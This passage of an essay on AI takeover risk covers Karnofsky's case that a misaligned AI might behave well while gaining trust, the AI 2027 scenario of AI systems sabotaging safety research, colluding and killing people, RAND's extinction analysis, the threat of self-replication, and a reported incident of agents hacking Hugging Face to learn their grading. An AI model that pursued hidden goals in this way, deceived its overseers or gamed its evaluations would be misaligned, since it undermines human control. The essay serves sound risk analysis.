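Still, the number of agents that could be run is rising quickly. Li and Bye found in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (2026) that the chips manufacturers will produce over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the best current models, or billions on cheaper ones. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives the upper bound as nearly 2 billion. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, attributes part of the recent growth to a 2.6-fold increase in computing power and the rest to hardware that runs agents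 more efficiently. The price of a given level of performance is also falling about 13-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. If that continued for one more year, a budget that paid for 7 million AI workers would pay for about 90 million of the same quality.

The hardware to run as many AIs as Karnofsky described could therefore exist several years before his date of 2036, though delays in building data centres may slow this down. Having the hardware would not guarantee that the AIs running on it were good enough at everything a takeover requires.

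### Money, allies and a base

Karnofsky expects the number of copies to grow beyond the first few hundred million. Each could do the work of a highly paid scientist, programmer or trader. Their income would pay for more hardware, and their research would make each copy cheaper to run, so even more copies could run. He thinks the resulting "virtual economy" could become at least as big as the human one.

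This growth would probably be slower than a calculation from today's wages suggests. A hundred million extra programmers could not all earn what programmers earn now, because the supply of programming would grow much faster than the demand for it. For comparison, *Counting AGIs* observes that a hundred million AIs as productive as typical American workers would be similar to doubling the US workforce, which had 135 million full-time workers in 2024. The AIs' wages would go to the companies that run them. Those companies might well spend the money on more AIs, but the growth would then depend on the companies, which could stop paying for it.

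If it became obvious that AIs were trying to defeat humanity, people could attack or shut down the few places that hold most of the servers. Karnofsky concludes that the AIs would need an "AI headquarters", property where they could safely run servers, do research and build equipment. Human allies could own it on paper, and the AIs might recruit these allies through deception, threats or a sincere promise to treat them better afterwards. A government might also agree to protect the AIs.

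At first, the base would not have to be strong enough to win a war. Many small countries are safe largely because attacking them isn't worth it, and Karnofsky thinks the AIs' base could become safe in the same way while outsiders were still unsure how serious the threat was. It could then expand until the AIs were ready to attack.

Karnofsky doesn't think people could avoid the problem by running only a few human-level AIs. That would leave a great deal of computing power available for other uses, which Carl Shulman describes as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." One AI that got free could rent some of this hardware, earn money and multiply, with little competition from other AIs.

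Either way, the AIs would have to get through an early period when they depended on other people's machines and had no way to deter an attack. Karnofsky calls his account of this period speculative and says his main concern is a huge, coordinated population of AIs, whichever route it takes. That is a reasonable worry, but it doesn't establish that such a population would win. Until one of the routes works, the size of the population depends on what the AIs' owners allow.

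### Replies to common objections

Karnofsky briefly answers several objections, including the objection that AIs have no bodies. He replies that they could hire people and operate machines remotely. This seems right, since many human leaders never do the physical work they order.

Another objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so none could overpower the rest. Karnofsky thinks this balance of power would not help if all the AIs sided with each other against humans. His reply assumes that the AIs share an aim, and he has since suggested that coordination may be their main obstacle. If they don't share an aim, large numbers of AIs could help prevent a takeover just as well as they could help carry one out. He told Wiblin and Harris that the future could turn out fine if safe AIs outnumbered dangerous ones and kept them in check, much as law-abiding people do with criminals.

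Critics also expect warning signs that would let people stop a takeover early. Karnofsky agrees that there would probably be some, but points out that in civil wars and revolutions people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning. Unlike a government facing rebels, however, the owners of an AI can pause it and examine thousands of its copies to learn how the rest would behave. This gives them a large advantage if they see a reason to use it.

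Some people ask whether an AI victory would be so bad, since AIs may have rights too. Karnofsky would welcome a compromise that respected those rights, but AIs able to defeat us completely would not need to compromise. He expects they would run the world by their own goals, which might have nothing to do with anything humans value.

### Behaving well and waiting

In 80,000 Hours' *#226*, an interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky described a strategy that may need no secret base. He had by then joined Anthropic, an AI company that his wife co-founded, so he has a financial stake in the industry. He said that the ideal plan for an AI that wanted to take over might be to "do absolutely nothing." It would be as helpful, honest and harmless as possible, and people would respond by giving it more and more responsibility and paying to make it more capable. By the time it acted, it would be writing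 everyone's software and running much of the economy.

If this worked, people would supply both the hardware and the authority that the AIs in the 2022 argument had to acquire for themselves. It would also put safety researchers in what Karnofsky calls an almost impossible position. They might find hints of deception inside the model, but those alone would hardly persuade anyone if the model had never done anything wrong. The hypothesis is also hard to test, because a patient schemer and a well-behaved AI act identically until the end, so good behaviour can't rule out the strategy and isn't evidence for it.

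The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised the main difficulty, which is that companies keep replacing their models. An AI that waits may be replaced by a newer model with different goals. Karnofsky agreed that this could give the AI a deadline. It would then have reason to interfere with its successors' training so that they shared its aims or at least cooperated with it. He thinks people should therefore watch the training process more closely than almost anything else. The AI would have to give another system the goals it wanted, which human researchers cannot yet do reliably, without anyone noticing.

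Alignment research adds to the time pressure on the AI, since it may expose the AI or produce a successor that really does what people want. But violence would be a poor response. Karnofsky considers a biological attack one of the worst strategies, because it would give the AI no control over anything and would make everyone as angry and alert as possible. An AI might do better to befriend people and complain, perhaps truthfully, that humans treat it unfairly. Its sympathisers would then make shutting it down politically harder.

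Karnofsky also admits that many AIs will not be so rational, and that some will cause trouble when it is foolish to do so. This matters more for a large population than for a single AI. If each of 300 million copies had a one-in-a-million chance per year of giving the plan away, about 300 would do so every year. People would probably dismiss some of these incidents as ordinary errors, but a few convincing ones would be enough to make them investigate the rest.

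### AI 2027

AI 2027 is the most detailed scenario of this kind. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AIs automate AI research. The research multiplier in the table is how many times faster OpenBrain improves its algorithms than it would without AI.

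| System | Date in the story | Copies | Research multiplier | Attitude to its makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Early 2026 | Not stated | 1.5 | Flatters them, with occasional lies in staged tests |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | Thousands | 3 | Mostly does what they intend |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 200,000 at 30 times human speed | 4 | Misaligned, but not plotting |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | 300,000 at 50 times human speed | 50 | Plots against them |
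| Agent-5 | November 2027 | 400,000 | Not stated | Loyal to Agent-4 |

Agent-3 shows how limited the gains from numbers alone can be. Its copies are equivalent to 50,000 of the world's best programmers working thirty times faster than humans, yet they only quadruple the pace of progress because they still have to wait for experiments and extra programming brings less and less benefit. Agent-4 supplies two and a half times as much labour (copies multiplied by speed) as the first Agent-3 workforce, but research goes more than twelve times faster. Most of that gain seems to come from Agent-4 being a better researcher than any human.

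Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon* argues more starkly that a laboratory should run no copies of an AI researcher if experiments are the bottleneck and the AI's ideas are no better than those of the best humans. Running the copies would use computing power that could have gone to experiments. This applies less to work such as law or administration, where there may be no experiments to compete with for computing power.

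Agent-4 follows the waiting strategy, but its monitors notice that it is probably sabotaging safety research, and somebody leaks the evidence. AI 2027 then splits into two endings. In one, a committee of company and government representatives slows down and people keep control. In the other, the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue because a Chinese rival that stole Agent-2 is only two months behind.

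Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 gives officials excellent advice and becomes indispensable to the government. It could attempt an open coup in late 2027, but it waits because people could probably still shut it down. In 2028 it directs the construction of robot factories in special economic zones, and by the end of the year the factories make a million robots a month. It also reaches a secret understanding with the Chinese AI, which is misaligned too. In 2029 the two countries agree to replace both AIs with a joint successor. The successor inherits the goals of both and kills nearly everyone in 2030.

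AI 2027 only partly supports the argument from numbers, because Agent-5 is far more intelligent than any human by the time it has secure control. However, AI 2027 also claims that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. If so, people's dependence on the AIs would matter more than superhuman persuasion. But officials come to depend on Agent-5 partly because its advice is better than anyone else's, and they might not trust AIs so quickly if the AIs were no better than human advisers.

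### Staying with the hardware

Agent-4 never tries to escape from its data centre. Lifland explained why in episode 50 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026). Leading companies control most of the specialised chips, so an escaped AI could not get much computing power without someone noticing. The AIs that stayed behind would improve faster than it did, and every attempt to spread would risk uniting people against it. By staying, an AI might gain influence over the company and then over the government. He thinks escaping makes most sense for an AI that cannot pass its goals to its successor and expects to lose no matter what it does.

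This suggests that Karnofsky's headquarters would be the AIs' second choice. It also means a small number of companies and governments could stop the AIs if they wanted to. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Because the hardware is in so few countries, fewer people would have to agree to a shutdown, but an AI trying to prevent one would also have fewer people to persuade.

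Counting copies can make it easy to overlook who controls the computers they run on. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies at fifty times human thinking speed on 6% of its computing power. The company would still decide how to use the other 94%, and it could also withdraw the 6%.

### What the scenario's authors have revised

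The dates have attracted the most criticism. The authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for very powerful AI to arrive, but their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2035. After critics, including the blogger titotal, found problems in the forecasting model, the authors corrected some of them and pushed the model's median back by a year and a half. Lifland told AXRP that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that outperforms top experts at essentially all cognitive work had moved from 2028 to 2030.

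AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, then shortened its forecasts. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Automated coding here means the point at which a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the forecasts slightly again. So the original dates were probably too early, but by less than the group thought at the start of 2026.

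What an AI would need for a takeover depends more on how fast AI progresses after reaching superhuman programming than on when it gets there. In the scenario, OpenBrain goes from superhuman programming to superintelligence in nine months. Lifland's median estimate for a similar transition is now two years, and he gives about a one-in-five chance that it would take more than ten. He also puts the probability that a misaligned AI would kill everyone below 50%, because keeping people alive would take so few of its resources.

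MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* instead criticises the hopeful ending, which it says contains "wildly optimistic miracles". Lifland partly agrees. He told AXRP that he and his colleagues tried to write a safer version in which people had more time to solve alignment, but could not make the necessary politics realistic.

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, questioned the assumption that one company leads. If three companies were tied, he argued, an AI that captured one of them might have the attention of only a third of the government. Lifland was unsure about this because he suspected that a small lead would grow and that governments would come to trust a single supplier.

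Slower progress would make the waiting strategy harder. Agent-4 has to pass its goals on to only one successor, which it finishes within about two months. Over several years, an AI might have to pass on its goals ten times. If each handover succeeded 90% of the time, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of all ten succeeding would be about 35%. Later models might be better at passing on their goals, but people would also have longer to study each model and change how they trained the next.

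## The view that physical and human obstacles make it very hard

People who hold the third view accept that an AI might become very capable, and even hostile, but doubt that this would be enough for a takeover. Humans are numerous, live far apart and can fight back, and an AI can use only the machines and institutions it can reach. The most detailed study on this side is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published at RAND in May 2025. They studied extinction rather than takeover, and most of the dispute about their work stems from that choice.

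### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team doubted that the usual forecasts, which often give AI a 0 to 10% chance of causing extinction by 2100, were much use for policy. They instead tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". They assumed an AI that intended to kill everyone and asked only whether it could. Neither the collapse of civilisation nor the death of nearly everyone counted as success.

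The team examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering (deliberately changing the climate). They do not think nuclear weapons would be enough, because even if an AI launched every warhead in the world, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors who could rebuild the population.

The team was less reassuring about pathogens and judged a pandemic to be a plausible extinction threat. Even so, a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The main obstacle for the AI is that some communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger, and it would have to reach them too.

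The result for geoengineering was also mixed. Speeding up ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, since people could move as far as the poles. A much stronger intervention could in principle make the whole Earth uninhabitable, but it would take a huge industrial effort, which the AI would have to hide from international monitoring.

Vermeer concludes that an AI would find it very hard, though not impossible, to cause extinction. This conclusion is weaker than the team's original hypothesis. Of the three technologies, they dismissed only nuclear weapons, and they qualified that judgment with "most likely".

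He also says that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would need four things:

1. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
2. It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories.
3. It would have to persuade people to help it, and keep its actions hidden for long enough.
4. It would have to carry on without human support, because the collapse of society would still leave survivors.

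The team thinks the attempt would fail unless the AI met all four conditions. The fourth is demanding because AI currently depends on people to keep its hardware and power supply running. The second and third are closely linked. People operate most dangerous systems, so an AI that could persuade the operators might not need any other way to gain access. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI that meets all four conditions, perhaps without intending to.

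He nevertheless opposes stopping AI development. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, better pandemic surveillance and tighter control of the industries that could alter the climate, all of which would also help against human attackers. He supports research on AI safety too. He argues that a halt makes sense only if people care little about AI's benefits. But whether that is true depends on how large the risk is and how much of it people should accept for those benefits, and studying the three technologies cannot settle either question.

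### Control before extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, replied a month later in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. Its main objection is that conquerors seldom kill everybody in the territory they want. They show enough strength to make further resistance seem pointless. In May 1940 the Netherlands, with nine million inhabitants, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could then cause extinction by any means it chose. The Observatory told a sceptical commenter that the AI would not need to hurry, since it might have billions of years.

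If control comes first, RAND's four requirements change considerably.

| Requirement | For causing extinction directly | For gaining control first |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The death of everyone | Any goal that control would serve |
| Physical systems | Enough to kill everyone | Enough to make people give in |
| Persuasion and secrecy | Until survivors can no longer save themselves | Until people can no longer resist |
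| Carrying on without humans | Necessary once society collapses | Unnecessary while people keep working |

The last row makes the biggest difference. An AI that ruled people could keep them alive to run the power stations, so it could take over long before it could do without them. If it later wanted them dead, it would still have to meet the fourth requirement, but it could prepare openly and use human labor to do so.

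The Rotterdam example makes gaining control look easier than it is. The German army had invaded four days earlier, and the bombing toll leaves out everyone who died in the fighting. The threat of more bombing worked because Germany clearly had the aircraft to carry it out. Germany already had its army when the example begins, whereas an AI would first need to acquire comparable force, or some other power over people, before anyone had a reason to surrender. German rule also ended after five years because other countries kept fighting. An AI would have to subdue or win over every state able to resist it, though if it succeeded, no outside country would be left to liberate the others.

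The Observatory does suggest some ways an AI could get such a hold. It might use the media to shape what people believe, so that they never resist, or steal money and hire people to do what it needs. The Observatory admits that these ideas are speculative and that calculation would do little to prove or disprove them.

The Observatory also complains that Vermeer and his colleagues gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three technologies. In its view, they were trying to predict the plans of something much smarter than themselves. This objection is fair, and it limits what the RAND study can rule out. But the Observatory didn't propose a fourth route. When a commenter asked for a concrete strategy, it again answered that control would make killing easy.

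The full RAND report presents AI as more dangerous than Vermeer's short summaries of it do. According to the Observatory, the report judges two of three ways AI might cause nuclear war to be serious risks, and its only reason for not calling them existential is that a single nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. A nuclear war would easily meet Sotala's threshold of ten million deaths, so even on RAND's account an AI might be able to devastate the world without being able to kill everyone.

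RAND has given good reasons to think that killing everyone would be difficult, even for an AI that was trying, but it did not test whether disempowering people would be equally difficult. The Observatory has shown that the number of deaths needed for extinction is the wrong measure of what a takeover requires, though this does not mean control would be easy to get.

### Power depends on access and adoption

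The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt for a more general reason that AI would get control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society gradually and under human direction. They expect AI's largest economic and social effects to take decades. They also consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent.

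Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument on the number of steps between an AI's ability and its effect on the world. Researchers first develop a capability, and companies then have to build a usable product around it. People need time to learn to use the product, and organisations and laws may have to change before it can have much effect. There is a limit to how fast each step can happen. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

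When people deploy an AI, they grant it access and authority, and they can limit both. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external to those systems". An AI could redesign itself to reason better, but that would not give it permission to run a power grid.

Narayanan and Kapoor also have some evidence that AI's social effects don't simply follow from technical advances. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of AI 2027, published predictions for the years up to 2026. They call his technical predictions "eerily accurate", but say he got even the direction of the social effects wrong, which he has conceded. One person's forecasts are a small sample, and effects that nobody can predict may also turn out worse than expected.

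Slow adoption is a better argument against rapid economic change than against a takeover. It would delay an AI that had to wait for people to trust it, but not necessarily one that misused access it already had. The companies that build AI are also among its earliest and heaviest users, so slow adoption by hospitals or ministries may matter less than how quickly the fastest laboratory adopts it. Narayanan and Kapoor treat their arguments about the economy and about safety as largely separate, and say that a reader can consistently accept one without the other.

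For safety, Narayanan and Kapoor rely mainly on control, which means limiting what an AI can do whatever its goals are. They think people can achieve this without solving alignment, and that it doesn't seem particularly hard. But this depends on people keeping the limits in place. If companies and governments remove them because AI works faster without them, they offer no protection. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this, and describe their view as a prescription as well as a prediction.

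They also doubt that AI will far surpass people in the skills most useful for getting round such limits. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, objected that there was no evolutionary reason for humans to have reached the highest possible level at either skill. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that biology doesn't fix human ability, because people get better as their tools, including AI, improve. This is a good reply if people have AI tools they can trust, but it helps much less if the AI advising them is also the one trying to mislead them.

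Narayanan has since become more cautious about one part of the argument. In the 2025 guide, he and Kapoor said that an AI improving itself would not lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles lie outside the AI. In a conference speech the following July, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as self-improvement. He wanted researchers to take that possibility seriously, though he was "not particularly losing sleep over it". The change is modest, but it leaves open the possibility that defenders of the first view consider most important. Narayanan still holds the main idea, and he discussed it that October in *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an episode of The Ezra Klein Show.

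### Noticing and stopping an uncontrolled system

All these obstacles are stronger if people notice what an AI is doing and stop it. An incident in July 2026 gives some idea of how well they might do this. During an evaluation, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) treat this as the most prominent of several recent incidents and look for a middle ground between cybersecurity experts and AI safety researchers.

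The incident partly supports the sceptics. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* that the agents reached four accounts, and that researchers considered their methods noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. But nobody stopped them in time. International Business Times reported in *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (2026) that researchers found warning signs from two months earlier, and that OpenAI acknowledged it should have responded faster to some early signs of unauthorised behaviour. So the defenders may have been able to stop the agents but failed to do so. An AI trying to take over would also have more reason to avoid detection than these agents, which were looking for their grades.

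Whether a late response is good enough depends on whether people get another chance. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract arguments about AI risk from Lex Fridman podcast interviews, then compared those of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist. LeCun argues that every technological breakthrough brings countermeasures, so attack and defence develop together. He expects people's own AI assistants to block manipulative AIs much as filters block spam, and new discoveries to spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy, like Yudkowsky, thinks that an existential catastrophe, unlike a cybersecurity failure, would leave no second chance.

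The two agree that extinction would be unacceptable and on what AI can do today. They disagree about how quickly dangerous abilities will arrive and whether people could recover from mistakes. Each could be right about a different stage. Countermeasures can improve after each limited failure, as LeCun expects, as long as no early failure is large enough to end that process. His defence also requires that the assistants keep acting in their users' interests.

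Where the AI is running makes a large difference to what people can do about it. A company can switch off a model on its own machines, but a copy elsewhere is much harder to deal with. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper from MIRI, points out that a leading model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run. If such a model could replicate autonomously, finding places to run and adapting to attempts to shut it down, stopping it could be extraordinarily difficult. (Barnett adds that some systems able to spread in this way might be incapable of large-scale harm.)

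Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) examines three last resorts against a dangerous AI that has already spread around the world: electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools to fight the rogue system. A government could in principle try any of them quickly and without waiting for others to agree. But the first two would damage systems that people need, and the third would require AI tools that the government could trust. Barnett thinks even these extreme measures might fail, since some data centres are shielded against electromagnetic pulses.

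A government would also have to decide to act. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times, in which participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to work out what the attack meant for national security before they could recommend a response to the president. In a real attack, the AI could use the time this took.

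Some people would rather make the targets harder to attack. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* discusses a RAND paper on designing practical safeguards for American infrastructure, meant to work even against a superintelligence. If these worked, they would protect people whoever or whatever was behind the attack, including a hostile state, a criminal with an obedient AI, or a company trying to seize power. They would not require anyone to solve alignment or keep dangerous models secret. But a defence that has to hold against every kind of attack would be very hard to build, particularly when nobody has been able to test the opponent's abilities.

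### How governments could lose the ability to intervene

Governments would find it far easier to stop a dangerous AI before anyone built it. Barnett asks what would have to remain true for governments to be able to restrain AI development if they came to believe it was too risky. He leaves aside whether they should do so now.

He considers a system in which states ban training runs that use more than a certain amount of computation, move most AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips and restrict research that would undermine the limit. States would also inspect one another, because no state is likely to comply for long if it suspects its rivals of cheating. People could still use existing models, which would make the system cheaper and more popular than a complete ban on AI.

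The paper lists fifteen ways in which this option could disappear, in four groups.

| What governments need | How they could lose it | Can they get it back? |
|---|---|---|
| The ability to find and monitor chips | Chips or chip factories spread too widely, or someone defeats the monitoring | Difficult if they spread; possible if only the monitoring fails |
| Dangerous training that still takes large clusters | Better algorithms, new kinds of AI, training spread across many sites, or failed limits on research | Almost impossible for algorithms and new kinds of AI; difficult for the others |
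| No dangerous model in existence | Someone trains one or releases it, or it can run and spread by itself | Almost impossible |
| The political will to act | Dependence on AI, a changed balance of power, company lobbying, refused inspections or weak enforcement | Difficult for the first two; possible for the rest |

The ratings are Barnett's judgements, not measurements, but there are strong reasons for some of them. Deleting a dangerous model, for instance, would not restore the earlier situation, because training ordinarily creates many copies on different machines and nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. Discoveries are also hard to undo. If researchers find a cheaper way to train AI, governments can restrict further research but cannot make people forget the method.

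The effect of better algorithms is easy to underestimate. If the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of $g$ each year, the time until it has fallen by a factor of $R$ is

$$t = \frac{\ln R}{\ln g}$$

Barnett cites estimates of $g$ that range from 3 to 60. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today. If $g$ is 3, somebody could train it in the same amount of time on 100 chips after about six years, and on one chip after about ten and a half. If $g$ is 60, they could do so after about twenty months and just under three years. This example assumes steady progress, which might not continue, and leaves out improvements in the chips. Still, a limit on large clusters would probably not work for long unless governments also slowed down research, and Barnett thinks they would need to do so for any pause longer than a few months.

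Several things still favour the governments. Computing power is concentrated, and a few factories make nearly all the best chips. Relatively few researchers can advance the most capable systems, so a state would find it hard to recruit many of them in secret. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep mistrust, which suggests that the United States and China might do the same for data centres. Missiles are easier to count than copies of a program, but inspectors would mainly be looking for chips.

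Dependence on AI is harder to deal with, because it would grow even if every AI behaved well. The more businesses, armies and individuals rely on AI, the more disruptive a restriction would be and the more people would oppose it. Karnofsky's patient AI would also use this dependence to gain power. Slow adoption, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect, would give governments longer to act before a restriction became too disruptive.

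Barnett cannot say when it would be too late to act, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or how to tell reliably in advance what a new model will be able to do. He also counts any model that could substantially help to build a harmful successor as dangerous, so governments might allow someone to build a dangerous model before anything visibly harmful had happened. He therefore wants governments to start tracking chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated, develop ways to monitor what chips are used for, require companies to report capabilities and incidents, and begin talks between the United States and China.

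None of these steps would stop AI development, and Barnett expects them to cost relatively little. People who share the third view could still object to them. In their original Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor warned that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, likely increasing inequality among other harms. They prefer resilience, the ability to absorb shocks and adapt. They would probably see Barnett's suggestion to limit direct sales of chips to small buyers as a step in the wrong direction, but better information about what AI can do fits both approaches.

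For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, RAND researchers asked 24 American specialists in early 2025 to assess eleven kinds of legal and policy measures against AI catastrophes. The specialists had limited optimism that most of the measures were feasible or desirable, and they became more sceptical over three rounds of questions. The researchers concluded that comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the near term. The survey took place before the incidents of 2026, which may have changed some minds about which measures are desirable, though perhaps not about what Congress would pass.

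## Which of the required capabilities AI systems have shown

Researchers can already test existing AI systems for some of the abilities a takeover would need. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), lists seven capabilities that could help an AI escape human control.

| Capability | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Agentic capabilities | Makes and carries out plans, uses tools and delegates tasks despite obstacles |
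| Deception | Systematically creates false beliefs in others, including about its own aims |
| Theory of mind | Infers and predicts people's beliefs, motives and reasoning |
| Situational awareness | Uses information about itself and its circumstances, such as whether somebody is testing it |
| Oversight evasion | Gets round monitoring or disables it |
| Persuasion | Convinces others to believe or do something |
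| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Creates or maintains copies or variants of itself |

The list is not exhaustive, and experts disagree about which combination of capabilities a takeover would require, and at what level. Evidence that AI systems had all seven would therefore not show that a takeover had become possible. Hacking is not listed separately, though the report mentions it as a way for an AI to stop people from regaining control. An AI would also need a tendency to use its capabilities against people, and a position that allowed it to do so.

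In February, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of these capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. Some measurements published since then show much stronger capabilities.

### Breaking into networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, builds simulated company networks to test whether AI models can break into them. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on one called The Last Ones, which is small and weakly defended. AISI then built harder networks in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. In December, AISI published the results for the hardest network, Zero Energy, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

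According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the designers of Zero Energy worked out the likely threats and reviewed the security of the design. Nobody deliberately planted a way in, so a model had to find unintended weaknesses.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in eleven, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve runs is a small sample, but a model with a 75% success rate would succeed in all twelve only about 3% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours without human help, at a median cost of $168. AISI said the speed of progress had surprised it (Geo News, *OpenAI models crack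 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026).

Three conditions made the test easier than a real attack might be. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and no defenders were watching the network and responding. The safeguards exist largely to stop people from misusing a model, so it is unclear how much they would hinder a model that attacked on its own initiative.

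For a takeover, the absence of defenders is probably the most important of the three. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on separate skills. Average success rose from 85% with Sol to 100% with Astra at finding and exploiting software flaws, and from 94% to 100% at simulated network attacks. Success at evasion, or staying hidden, rose only from 51% to 52%. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which suggests that Zero Energy, though much more secure than The Last Ones, is not the hardest kind of target a real attacker would face.

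OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. After preliminary tests, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and AISI thinks its own result supports the rating for both Astra models. Even a model at this level might not be able to keep control of a network it had broken into, because the owners can disconnect the network, restore it from backups or call the police. AISI did not simulate any of these responses.

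Negative results in this field go out of date quickly. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) reported that models available by the end of January consistently failed hacking challenges that required long-range planning and rarely recovered after a failed first attempt. The paper's tests differed from AISI's, so the two results can't be used to calculate a rate of progress, but the limits reported in February no longer held by December.

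### Copying an AI to another machine

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026) tested whether models, when instructed, could break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working copy of an AI there. A run counted as a success if the copy could answer requests. Some models refused, so the table gives the success rate both including and excluding refusals.

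| Model doing the copying | What it copied | Success, leaving out refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | A Qwen model | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | A Qwen model | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | A Qwen model | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | A Qwen model | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% | 27% |

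Scores improved strikingly in under a year, but the Claude and GPT models did not copy themselves. They had no access to their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so they installed a Qwen model that anyone can download. Their scores measure how well they can set up an AI on a machine they have broken into, which is only part of what they would need to do to spread.

In another experiment, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from one machine to a second, and successive copies did the same to a third and a fourth. The machines were on three continents, and the sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human intervention. The researchers then stopped it. In a separate series with the larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19% for the first copy to 9% for the second and 6% for the third.

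Such a population grows only if each copy produces, on average, more than one working successor before somebody shuts it down. At a success rate of 6%, a copy would need about seventeen attempts to produce one successor, and at 81% usually only one or two. This assumes that each copy can find suitable machines, which may be the least realistic part of the experiment. Air and colleagues told the agents which server to attack, and they think that finding vulnerable servers with the right chips is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory. Their targets also lacked the layers of defence that real systems have.

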